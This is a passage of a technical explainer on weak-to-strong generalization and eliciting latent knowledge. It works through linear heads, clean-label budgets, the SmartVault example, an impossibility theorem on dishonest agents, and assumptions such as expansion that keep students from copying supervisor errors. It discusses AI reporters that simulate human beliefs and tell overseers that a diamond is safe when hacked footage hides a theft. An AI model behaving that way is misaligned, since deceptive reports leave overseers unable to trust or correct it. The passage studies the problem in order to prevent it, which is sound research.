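The only unknown quantity needed to determine whether training on one supervisor helps is ⟨f, g − s⟩. It is an average over all questions, so a sample of clean labels can estimate it. The number of labels required depends on the noise and the size of the gain, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

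Choosing the best mixture of several trained students is a larger task. With n clean labels, the expected extra error compared with the best mixture is at most

v²d/n

where v² is a limit on the average squared size of a clean label, and d measures how many directions remain unresolved. For m supervisors, d is at most m − 1, the number of independent differences between their students. It can be lower, and even fractional, if someone knows exactly how the supervisors were trained. Li and Cai prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their simulations, the extra error came to 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times σ²/n for d = 2, 4 and 8, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. They ran no experiments on real models, and the theory covers squared error and students whose outputs depend linearly on the labels.

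The formula doesn't include the number of entries in the representation. Training on weak labels has already set every weight in each student, whether a student has two weights or 2,560, so the clean labels are needed only to compare a few finished students.

Suppose that a developer has two finished heads, one that outputs the truth and one that simulates the supervisor, and doesn't know which is which. They differ in one direction, so d is at most 1. If answers are yes-or-no and clean labels are error-free, one clean label on a question where the heads disagree shows which is which. The developer can find such a question by running both heads on unlabelled data. If the clean labels instead cover random questions, they may miss every disagreement. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer needs 14 labels if the supervisor is right 80% of the time, 29 if it is right 90% of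 the time and 299 if it is right 99% of the time. Li and Cai find that the same problem can account for most of the labels needed in general, because random labels may not include a rare kind of question on which the students differ.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested a choice of this kind on real judges, using a few trusted labels to decide whether to correct a given judge for a given bias. With ten or more trusted labels, the method made no unwarranted corrections in 6,000 decisions, although the sample could only rule out a rate above 6%. The corrections substantially improved the rankings from five cheap judges but made no difference for frontier models.

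These choices need few clean labels because someone has already identified the alternatives. A developer who has only a head trained on the weak labels has nothing to compare it with. Li and Cai's bound still holds, but the best mixture of one student is that student, with all its errors. If the truth could be any function in the span, the developer has to find it from the clean labels alone. For real-valued answers and a representation with 2,560 independent entries, that generally takes 2,560 error-free labels, or a further assumption about where the truth is likely to be. The reduction in labels therefore depends on having a short list of candidates that includes the truth or something close to it.

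Measuring accuracy also takes many correct labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result from *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of correct labels needed for the evaluation.

### Clean labels for questions that are hard to check

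A clean label can distinguish the two heads only where the supervisor is wrong, and supervisors are often wrong because the question is hard to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can't give direct feedback on answers about things they can't observe. But someone else may be able to observe them. The paper's example is Neptune, which most scientists had no way to observe but Johann Galle could see through a telescope.

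Sometimes the true answers are already on record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests whether a model can tell which of two blog posts is by a man. Human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a model trained on the true labels reached 80%. The true labels came with the dataset, so nobody had to be good at the task to provide them. Such records are convenient for experiments, but they are missing for many of the questions that developers most want a model to answer. Developers can get some of the missing answers by waiting for outcomes, for example when a program that passed review later fails.

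Labels from a more careful expert may not show which direction is the truth, because the expert can be biased too. Li and Cai note that if clean labels contain an unknown bias, they determine only the truth plus that bias. For example, a senior reviewer who is also fooled by tidy code would confirm the head that simulates the supervisor, no matter how many programs they checked.

Another option is to collect clean labels on easy questions and hope that what the model learns carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests this approach, known as easy-to-hard generalization, on data containing features that are more salient to the model than the truth. Easy questions can help choose between two heads only if the heads disagree on some of them. In the code example, the heads don't disagree on any of the easy questions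 if nobody can check tidy broken programs.

It may be possible to learn about the supervisor's errors without checking any answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues could estimate a judge's bias once they used paired renderings of answers. Similarly, a developer could reformat a tidy program to look untidy and send it back to the reviewer. Reformatting doesn't affect whether a program works, so if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. This would rule out the simulating head in the code example, whose output changes along with the reviewer's. But the developer has to know which edits leave the truth unchanged, which may be unclear for harder questions.

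*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on several levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it to answer to the standard of an ideal evaluator. The training data contain no labels from that evaluator, so a model that would only repeat the judgements of the best evaluator seen in training can fit the data just as well as one that would meet the ideal standard.

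## How does this relate to the human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge?

Choosing between a truth direction and a supervisor-simulating direction is a small, solvable version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), two years before *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appeared. They asked how to train a model to report what it has inferred about the world when people can't check the answers.

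### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner leaves the controls to an AI system. The system relies on a predictor, which takes some camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human.

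Many of these plans are too complicated for the human to follow, so the human must judge them by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, may look as good as one that stops a thief. But a predictor that correctly forecasts the footage from a hacked camera presumably represents, somewhere in its computation, that the camera no longer shows the room.

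An obvious way to extract this information is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The developers train the reporter on human labels for scenarios that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

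To see what else the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. A direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into values of the human's variables. The human might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports the matching location.

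A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and predicts what a human who saw them would believe. If the faked footage is convincing enough, it answers that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor's variables represent the diamond as being in the robber's bag. In scenarios that people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, for example, still uses these terms.

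### Two reasons why imitation might win

Earlier in 2021, Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* had called the two outcomes the intended policy and the instrumental policy. The intended policy answers honestly to the best of the model's ability. The instrumental policy gives whatever answers get a low loss, which means predicting what people would say when the labels come from people.

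Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. One is that this policy may be simpler than answering honestly. A model that already predicts people as part of its main task can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas honest answers may require new machinery to translate the model's internal concepts into words. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the honest part of the model takes 10,000 bits to specify and the imitating part takes 1,000, so training that favors simpler models would produce imitation.

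The other reason is that people make predictable mistakes, which the instrumental policy reproduces and the intended policy does not. The advantage this gives the instrumental policy grows with the number of labels, while a difference in simplicity counts only once. Suppose a supervisor gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, whatever the true answer, and the intended policy can only treat these mistakes as random. Describing each label then takes about 0.72 more bits with the intended policy than with a policy that predicts the mistakes exactly. Even if the intended policy were simpler by 9,000 bits, about 12,500 labels would cancel that difference. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would take about 790,000 labels.

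In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the human simulator can build a model of people from scratch, even if the predictor doesn't already have one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider this the harder case. If a method only stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter could still learn about people independently.

### When the labels contain mistakes

In the linear example, the pretrained network corresponds to the predictor and the head to the reporter. The truth direction corresponds to the direct translator, and the supervisor-simulating direction to the human simulator. If the training labels contain any mistakes, the human simulator fits them strictly better than the direct translator does.

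Christiano and colleagues make the same point informally. In an appendix on data errors, they write that avoiding the human simulator requires, in some sense, labels with no systematic error. They still leave mistakes out of most of their analysis, for two reasons. They argue that perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem, because both reporters would fit them equally well. They also argue that a training method that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect should tolerate a small rate of mistakes.

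That margin depends on how many examples it takes to train an honest reporter. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will probably leave no mistakes in the training set. A billion examples would require a rate of about 1 in a billion. Even that may be achievable, according to the appendix, because developers can drop any question people are unsure about and recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most.

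### When every label is correct

Now suppose that the developers have removed every question that the supervisor gets wrong, so f and g agree throughout the training data. Let the representation have two entries, af(x) and bg(x), where a and b are positive numbers that set the salience of each feature. A head with weights p and q outputs

apf(x) + bqg(x)

On the training questions this equals (ap + bq)f(x), so every head with ap + bq = 1 has zero error. The weights (1/a, 0) output the truth, (0, 1/b) output the supervisor's answer, and infinitely many mixtures of the two fit equally well.

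Gradient descent, which reduces the error by adjusting the weights in small steps, settles on one particular mixture. Each step adds some multiple of the training representations to the weights, and all of these lie along the line through (a, b). If the weights start at zero, they stay on that line, which contains only one head that fits the labels:

p = a/(a² + b²), q = b/(a² + b²)

This is called the minimum-norm head, because it has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the heads that fit. Its output on any question, including ones unlike the training data, is

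(a²f + b²g)/(a² + b²)

The output is correct where f and g agree. Where their yes-or-no answers differ, the more salient feature determines the sign. Suppose the truth is −1 and the supervisor would say +1. With a = 2 and b = 1, the output is −0.6, which has the correct sign. With a = 1 and b = 2, it is +0.6, and with a = b it is zero. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the answer depends on how large pretraining happened to make each feature. It also depends on the starting weights, because training never changes their component perpendicular to (a, b).

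Once some labels are wrong, salience can help the truth only if something keeps training from the perfect fit. A penalty on large weights does this, and so creates the margin that the appendix describes. Suppose that training minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and that a fraction ε of the labels are mistakes. On questions where the truth and the supervisor differ, the sign of the head's output is correct as long as

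λ((1 − 2ε)/b² − 1/a²) > 4ε(1 − ε)

With a = 2, b = 1 and λ = 0.1, this holds until about 1.8% of the labels are wrong. This margin for error shrinks to zero as λ approaches zero, and there is no margin if the supervisor's answer is at least as salient as the truth.

Better labels can also fail to distinguish a reporter that tells the truth from one that simulates a better-informed person. For example, a trusted person could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fit these labels badly, but one that simulates a person who checks for every trick a human could think of might fit them perfectly. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

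### What the linear example leaves out

In the linear example, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers gives the truth. For Christiano and colleagues, this is close to the easy case. If a single neuron recorded whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could look for it directly, although they might instead find a neuron for "a human thinks the diamond is in the room". In the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals.

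One example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally and always contains five live cells. To report whether an object is present, the direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells, while the human simulator only has to model how objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the translator's description grows faster than the simulator's, so the simulator is simpler for large enough objects.

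This example may not contain a truth direction. A weighted sum of cells can't in general indicate whether a given pattern occurs somewhere in a region, even though the predictor's state determines the answer.

Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* expresses the difficulty in two formulas. Let ω be the observations, s a course of events described in the human's concepts and s′ a course of events described in the model's. P and P′ are the probabilities that the human and the model assign to these events, and c is a function that converts the model's concepts into the human's. For a question q,

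human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

The intended answer requires c, which might have to group tiny parts into objects or match an unfamiliar classification of plants to the human word "tree". The human answer requires the human's model of the world but not c. Christiano thought the human answer could well be simpler, but he called the argument shaky and did not believe that human cognition works this way. In the linear example, c is just the weight 1/a.

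The two problems also differ in where the student has to perform well. In the zero-gain construction, the training and test questions come from the same distribution, and the supervisor makes mistakes on both. Anyone with correct answers to the test questions can see that the student has gained nothing. An ELK reporter learns from cases that people can judge, and its developers then rely on it in cases that people can't. A human simulator could therefore pass every test that uses only cases people can judge. The minimum-norm example is closer to ELK in this respect.

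ELK also has no agreed definition of what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues rely on clear cases, such as a predictor that predicts the footage correctly only because it has taken the theft into account. Linear decodability is a precise but much narrower substitute.

### Does a human simulator have to model humans?

One objection is that answering correctly need not be a more complicated goal than predicting people. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* considers a model trained on questions that people have answered without mistakes. To predict their answers, the model would have to reason as they do and also represent that it is predicting them. Working out the answer doesn't require that second step. So with perfect labels, it isn't obvious why training should produce a model that aims to please its human judges.

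The same post replies that the complexity lies in the reporter's structure, whatever its goal. A direct translator has to find and convert information inside a large predictor with unfamiliar concepts. It may be simpler for the reporter to ignore most of that information and do its own reasoning from the footage, perhaps much as a human would. Without aiming to deceive anyone, such a reporter gives wrong answers to hard questions because it never learned to use the predictor's information. On this view, "human simulator" is a misleading name, since the reporter need not represent humans.

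The code example fits this reading, since the two-number student copies every verdict without modeling the reviewer. But the reply applies less well to linear heads in one respect, because a linear head, unlike a reporter with many layers, can't do its own reasoning and depends on features that pretraining has already produced.

The objection also depends on perfect labels. The post acknowledges that the more human biases the labels contain, the more likely the model is to learn to predict what humans think.

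### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show how variables affect one another. Some variables are chance events, one is the agent's decision (here, its answer) and one is the utility, or the score that training rewards. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe when it answers. A change in circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge at a weather station, alters the probabilities of some variables. An agent is robustly capable if it responds optimally to every such change.

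The paper distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A truthful answer is true, while an honest answer is the one that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent has observed. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally make a call that is honest but false.

Because some facts are hidden from the developers, the agent scores 1 for matching an evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. An optimal agent then gives the evaluator's most likely answer, because that earns the highest expected score.

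This corresponds to the linear case with mistakes in the labels, except that the score counts only matches. In the code example, the reviewer's approval of tidy broken programs is learnable. If the reviewer approved only a random 40% of them, the most likely verdict on each would be rejection, which is correct. An optimal agent would then reject them all, and the theorem would not apply.

The paper's impossibility theorem covers the case where training rewards honesty and agreement with the evaluator equally. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. The proof compares a scoring rule that rewards the most probable true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both rules reward the same answers during training, so an agent that always follows the evaluator does as well there as an honest one. It becomes dishonest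 only where the evaluator is wrong. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the agent that follows the evaluator.

The paper calls a training strategy indifferent if, for all the developers know, it might produce either the honest agent or the simulator. The theorem shows that such a strategy can't guarantee honesty, but it gives no estimate of how often the result will be a simulator. Real training procedures are biased towards some solutions over others that fit equally well, as the minimum-norm head illustrates. In that example, a developer who knows that a is larger than b can predict that the head will favour the truth, but one who doesn't know a and b can't rule out either outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a training bias that developers know to be favourable, though it does cover one they don't know about.

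The paper also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address cases where their concepts differ. Its theorem about learnable mistakes holds for almost all diagrams in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only the score.

### Heads that read internal activations

The paper summarises its result as applying to training strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour. Ordinary training of a linear head is such a strategy, even though the head reads a model's internal activations, because the loss compares only the head's outputs with labels. Two heads that give the same outputs on the training questions have the same loss, whichever activations they use. Reading activations changes which functions the head can compute and which are easy to learn, but it adds no feedback about whether the answers are honest.

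To go beyond behaviour, training would have to consider how the reporter arrives at its answers. It could, for example, penalise a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late, such as the predicted footage that a human simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which this fails. A robber hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the predictor has computed the hack, a dishonest reporter can already answer that the diamond is safe, because that is what the human will believe. An honest reporter has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the robber steals it.

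The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviewed 197 proposals, including several families that used the predictor's activations in ways like this. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the activations even when the footage is the same, since a human simulator should ignore such differences. But a simulator could use the activations as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations the human considers possible, so its answers would vary without being more honest. The organisation awarded 32 prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already listed, and described a further counterexample to each of the main prize-winning approaches.

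The researchers imagined the predictors in these counterexamples because they wanted a method that works whatever a model has learned. The counterexamples are therefore weak evidence about the networks that developers train, which might represent the truth in a form that is easy to find. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

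## Which assumptions make the supervisor's errors impossible for the student to fit?

A linear head can copy its supervisor's errors only if they lie in or near the span of its features. A proof that the student will outperform its supervisor must therefore assume that part of the error, called Qe above, lies outside that span, unless something stops training short of the best fit. Some theories assume that the two models rely on different features. Others assume that the student gives similar answers to similar questions, or that the supervisor's mistakes are random.

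### Supervisors and students with different features

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a supervisor that is itself a linear head. The supervisor trains on n labels that are correct apart from random noise of variance σ², then labels N new questions for the student. The supervisor's representation has d_w independent features and the student's has d_s. The overlap k is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two feature spaces. It is 0 if the spaces are at right angles, and d_w if the student has all of the supervisor's features.

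Both models can represent the truth almost exactly, so nearly all of the supervisor's error comes from the noise in its training labels. If the features follow a normal distribution and there are enough labels to determine the weights, the average errors due to noise are

supervisor: σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ²(k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)) / (n − d_w − 1)

In the k shared dimensions, the student inherits all of the supervisor's noise, and adding weak labels doesn't reduce it. In the remaining d_w − k dimensions, the noise is multiplied by d_s/N. The group's simulations used 200 features for the supervisor and 100 for the student. With 10,000 weak labels, the formula gives a student error that is 6% of the supervisor's when k is 10 and 46% when k is 90.

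Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of naming a car's brand from a photograph. Suppose the supervisor identifies the brand from the car's design and the student uses the logo. Noise in the supervisor's training labels makes it mislabel certain designs. A student that represents only logos has no direction that reproduces those errors, because they are almost unrelated to anything it represents. For this student, the errors act like random noise and average out over many photographs.

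If the student's features include all of the supervisor's, then k = d_w. The second term disappears, the two errors are equal, and the student gains nothing, however many weak labels it gets. The noise was random when the supervisor trained on it, but training turned it into a fixed weighting of features, which the student can copy. As before, the student can still gain if it has too few labels to copy its supervisor well. For two models with the same features, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) finds a gain only for an intermediate number of weak labels. With fewer, the student learns too little, and with more, it inherits the supervisor's noise.

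The assumption fails if the student recognises both logos and designs, which seems likely for a larger model trained on more photographs. To support the assumption, Dong and colleagues cite evidence that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer features for a given task. If the supervisor has 200 features and the student has 100, k is at most 100 and the student removes about half of the error. But these counts depend on a cutoff, which Dong and colleagues set at 99% of the representation's variance for real networks. A feature in the last 1% is still in the span, and a head trained on plenty of labels with almost no penalty on its weights can use it.

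The overlap between real networks is also hard to measure, because the fifth entry of one network's representation has no particular relation to the fifth entry of another's. In an experiment on estimating people's ages from photographs, Dong and colleagues matched networks of different sizes with a random rotation. On average, this gives an overlap of d_s·d_w/D, where D is the larger number of entries, regardless of which features the networks share. So the lower overlaps found with better students are evidence more about the number of features than about shared ones. A more direct test would measure how well weighted sums of one network's entries reproduce the other's on the same unlabelled questions.

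The formula leaves out systematic errors, which are mistakes that don't come from noise. For these, the paper proves only that the student's error is at most the supervisor's plus whatever the student can't represent. When the simulated noise was as small as the systematic errors, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

### Errors from the limits of the supervisor's representation

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) analyse errors that a supervisor makes because its representation lacks something. For each model, they compute a kernel, a table of how similarly the model represents each pair of questions. The kernels use only the principal part of each representation, the part they can measure reliably from a sample of questions.

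Let y be the list of true answers to n questions. From the supervisor's kernel, the researchers construct a matrix P_w that turns y into the answers the supervisor can learn. The student's kernel gives a similar matrix P_s. Without regularization, both matrices are projections. Now compare the student with a copy of itself that trained on correct labels. The average squared difference between their predictions is approximately

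prediction gap = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/n

where I leaves a list unchanged and ‖·‖² here adds up the squares of its entries. The list (I − P_w)y is what the supervisor fails to learn, and P_s keeps the part of it that the student can represent. That part is the error the student inherits.

In the paper's worked example, the truth y has variance 1, and the supervisor's only useful feature is √0.6·y + √0.4·ζ, where ζ is unrelated to y. The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + √0.24·ζ, which has an error of 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.4. The student's principal representation is y, so the student reproduces the supervisor's shortfall of 0.4y but not the ζ term, and its error is 0.4² = 0.16.

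This student also has many small, random features. They let it fit the weak labels on the training questions almost perfectly, including the mistakes, but this memorisation barely affects its answers to new questions. Its misfit is therefore near zero on the training questions and 0.24 on new ones, and only the second figure matches the gain. A developer who measures misfit on the training questions could wrongly conclude that the student has learned to simulate its supervisor.

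Now suppose that ζ is also one of the student's principal features. The student then inherits both parts of the error, 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4, and gains nothing. The same happens whenever the student's features contain the supervisor's. Without regularization, P_s leaves anything the supervisor can output unchanged, so P_sP_w = P_w and

prediction gap = ‖(P_s − P_w)y‖²/n = supervisor's error − student's error with correct labels

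Xue and colleagues prove that, with little regularization and a well-behaved representation, the student's error is approximately the prediction gap plus the error it would have if trained on correct labels. Under containment, this sum equals the supervisor's error, so the gain is zero. The formula for noise gives the same result, although it describes a different source of error.

If instead the supervisor has all of the student's features, then P_sP_w = P_s and the prediction gap is zero. A supervisor that has fitted the truth as well as it can makes no errors along its own features, so the student has none to copy. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes a similar division for linear regression, in which the student copies the supervisor's precision on concepts it has learned and suppresses its noise elsewhere, but is also limited by what the supervisor cannot represent.

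Failure is plausible when the supervisor relies on a superficial cue. Suppose ζ is essay length, which a small model partly confuses with quality. A larger model can also detect length, and probably represents it at least as precisely. The student in the worked example avoids the error only because it happens not to represent ζ.

The formula contains the true answers, but we can bound it without them by using the size of the matrix P_s(I − P_w), meaning the most it can stretch any list of answers. Xue and colleagues computed this size for 150 small transformers that supervised a model of molecules, and for groups of language models that included 52 models in total. In each setting, they kept the student fixed and changed the supervisor. Smaller values correlated with higher student accuracy, even when they finetuned all the weights of a language model student.

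This makes the measure useful for comparing supervisors, but it doesn't show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. With exact projections, it equals 1 whenever the student has even one feature at right angles to all of the supervisor's, whether or not that feature matters for the task. In practice, regularization makes this less extreme, and the experimenter has to choose how much regularization to assume.

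Knowing how the supervisor learned can help further. Li and Cai show that, given the exact rule that turned the truth into the supervisor's answers, unlabelled data determine the gain if and only if the student's outputs contain nothing the rule would have discarded. For a supervisor trained by least squares, this condition holds whenever one model's features contain the other's. A human reviewer has no known rule of this kind and no kernel to compute.

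### Similar questions with the same answer

Lang and colleagues make no assumption about the supervisor's features. They define a question's neighbourhood as a set of similar questions, such as paraphrases of a film review. A student is robust on a question if it gives the same answer to that question and all its neighbours. A weaker version of the theory allows a small share of exceptions.

Among questions with the same true answer, expansion roughly requires that those the supervisor labels wrongly have many neighbours that it labels correctly. The precise condition applies to any group of correctly labelled questions that some possible student answers correctly and robustly. If the group makes up a fraction p of the correctly labelled questions, and p is above some minimum q, then more than a fraction cp of the wrongly labelled questions must be neighbours of the group. The constant c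 measures the strength of the expansion.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate on these questions, which must be below one half. If the student is robust on most of them and fits the weak labels reasonably well, then

student's error rate ≤ disagreement with weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α/(1 − 2α)) × share of questions on which it is not robust

The middle term is negative when c is above 2/3, so a robust student that fits the weak labels well can have a much lower error rate than α.

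An exact copy of the supervisor can't meet these conditions, because it can be robust on at most a fraction q of the correctly labelled questions. If it were robust on more, expansion would imply that some wrongly labelled questions were neighbours of the questions it was robust on. Robustness would force the copy to answer those neighbours correctly, and it would then differ from the supervisor.

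Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". One negative review calls watching the film "an incredible burden", so the rule wrongly labels it positive. If "horrible" replaces "incredible", the rule correctly labels the review negative. A robust student gives both versions the same answer, so it must disagree with one of the labels. A student that detects the rule's words can match both labels, but it then violates the robustness condition by changing its answer when the reviewer's opinion has not changed.

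A robust student must give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood, so it fits the labels there best by matching the majority. If a review has ten versions and the rule labels seven correctly, the student fits best by being right about all ten, but if the rule labels only three correctly, it fits best by being wrong about all ten.

The experiment used IMDb film reviews. The rule labels only 6% of them, because most contain neither word, and it is more reliable on negative reviews. Lang and colleagues trained two linear heads on the rule's labels, one using word counts as input and the other using SentenceBERT representations.

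| | Negative reviews the rule labels | Positive reviews the rule labels | All reviews | All reviews, after training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 89.5% | 67.1% | n/a | n/a |
| Word-count head | 89.5% | 67.1% | 50.1% | 84.9% |
| SentenceBERT head | 95.5% | 69.1% | 81.8% | 89.4% |

The word-count head copied the rule exactly and labeled all other reviews negative. Trained on correct labels, the same kind of head reached 84.9%, so its representation contains both an approximate truth direction and an exact supervisor-simulating direction. Training on the rule's labels found the supervisor-simulating direction. The SentenceBERT head couldn't fit the rule's labels exactly.

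For negative reviews, the researchers measured an expansion of 0.85, and the SentenceBERT head clearly outperformed the rule. For positive reviews, they measured an expansion of 0.50, and the head improved on the rule by an average of 2 points, less than the variation between training runs. The worst of five runs did slightly worse than the rule. The theory predicted this difference between the two classes. But the researchers measured expansion with a heuristic search that may have missed the groups with the weakest expansion, and their calculated limits left out the term for questions on which the student is not robust. Expansion and improvement went together in this one experiment, but the results don't establish that the guarantee applied.

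Expansion fails if the supervisor's mistakes survive rewording. Most paraphrases of a sarcastic review are still sarcastic, so a supervisor that misses sarcasm mislabels the whole neighbourhood. A student can then copy the mistake and still be perfectly robust to paraphrasing. Likewise, a code reviewer who misunderstands a library would approve a program that misuses it, however the programmer lays it out.

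Testing for expansion also requires knowing which labels are wrong. Lang and colleagues had the true labels, and used a classifier trained on them to make sure that paraphrases kept their sentiment. Robustness is easier to test, using rewordings known to leave the true answer unchanged.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Random mistakes are the easiest for a student to correct. Mistakes are random in this sense when the supervisor's error averages zero among all questions with the same representation. The error is then uncorrelated with every function of the representation, so Pe is zero and no weighting of the representation's entries can reproduce any of the error. For a linear head, the error only has to be uncorrelated with each entry.

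With a limited number of labels, the head still fits some of the noise by chance. If d entries determine the head's answer, the noise has variance v and the mistakes on different questions are independent, then N labels leave an expected error of about

‖Pe‖² + vd/N

where e is now the average error for each representation. More labels reduce only the second term.

Suppose a reviewer misjudges 10% of programs at random, regardless of what the programs are like. As with the earlier 90%-accurate supervisor, the average verdict is 0.8 times the truth, and the rest is noise with variance 0.36. If the student's representation has 2,560 entries and contains a truth direction, the error from noise is about 0.036 with 25,600 labels and 0.0036 with 256,000. As the number of labels grows, the student's answers approach 0.8 times the truth, which has the correct sign on every program.

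Another reviewer is also wrong 10% of the time, but only about tidy programs that don't work. If the student represents that kind of program, more labels don't help. Averaging ten verdicts on each program doesn't help either, whether they come from the same reviewer or from ten who share the weakness, because averaging removes a mistake only if some verdicts don't contain it or err in the opposite direction.

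Lang and colleagues point out that a supervisor that is a model or a rule usually gives the same answer to a question every time, so its mistakes aren't random in themselves. They can only be random relative to a particular student, whose representation doesn't contain whatever causes them. The misjudged car designs are noise to a student that represents only logos, but a student that also represents designs can predict them. People, however, make some mistakes for reasons unrelated to the question. If a reviewer approves broken code when tired, no student can predict this from the code alone, though one that also sees the time of each review might.

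Mistakes can also stop being random when the mix of questions changes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels in photographs where most cows are in pastures and most camels are in deserts. The supervisor's features mix the animal with whether the background is typical, and the student's features separate the two better.

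Suppose 40% of the supervisor's training photographs have untypical backgrounds, compared with 10% of the photographs it labels for the student and half of those in the test. Let p be the number of dimensions that the supervisor uses for the background, including a constant, and r the squared distance between typical and untypical photographs in those dimensions, relative to their spread. If the student represents backgrounds in a completely different way and has unlimited weak labels, then, apart from a common factor,

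supervisor's error = p + (0.5 − 0.4)²r = p + 0.01r

student's error = 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)²r = 1 + 0.09r

The student does worse than its supervisor if r is greater than 12.5(p − 1). Having different features from the supervisor doesn't prevent this. The supervisor's mistakes about backgrounds cancel best over a mix of photographs like the one it trained on. Over a different mix, more of the error remains on average, and the head fits it using features of the animal.

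Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with real photographs, training heads on fixed representations from several pretrained networks. When the supervisor was trained on a very unbalanced set, students gained on all four datasets if their own photographs were equally unbalanced. The gains shrank as the students' photographs became more balanced, which would normally count as an improvement in the data.

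### More capable students

*Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent theory as finding that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows correction. Whether correction becomes easier or harder as students improve depends on which assumption is made. Xu and colleagues observe that theories based on misfit often assume that the student can represent the truth, without explaining why a gain usually requires a larger student. A larger student is more likely to satisfy that assumption, but it may also represent more of what causes the supervisor's errors.

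The expansion condition depends on the student in a less obvious way. It applies to every group of questions that some possible student answers correctly and robustly, so making the student more flexible adds groups that must satisfy it.

| Assumption | What it forbids | Can anyone check it without clean labels? | Does a more capable student make it more plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different features | The student representing the features behind the supervisor's errors | Partly, by comparing two models' representations on unlabelled questions; not for a human supervisor | Less, if the student adds new features to the supervisor's; more, if it relies on fewer and different ones |
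| Expansion | Large groups of wrong labels without correctly labelled neighbours | No, because the test depends on knowing which labels are wrong | Somewhat less, because more groups of questions have to satisfy it |
| Robustness | Answers that change between versions of a question with the same true answer | Yes, if the versions are known to have the same true answer | Unclear: the student is better at recognising equivalent questions, but also at detecting the cues that mislead the supervisor |
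| Random errors | Mistakes that the student could predict from its representation | No; repeated labels reveal accidents but not consistent mistakes | Less, if something in the question causes the mistakes; no change for pure accidents |

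## Can training favour the truth even when the supervisor's errors are encoded?

When the supervisor's errors lie in the student's span, the best fit to the weak labels is a copy of the supervisor, so the student can outperform the supervisor only if it doesn't reach that fit. A penalty on large weights, a short training run or a shortage of weak labels can each keep the student from reaching it. These mostly limit what the student learns in directions where its representation varies little. The student therefore does better than the supervisor if the errors lie in those directions, and worse if the truth lies there.

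### A ridge regression with two features

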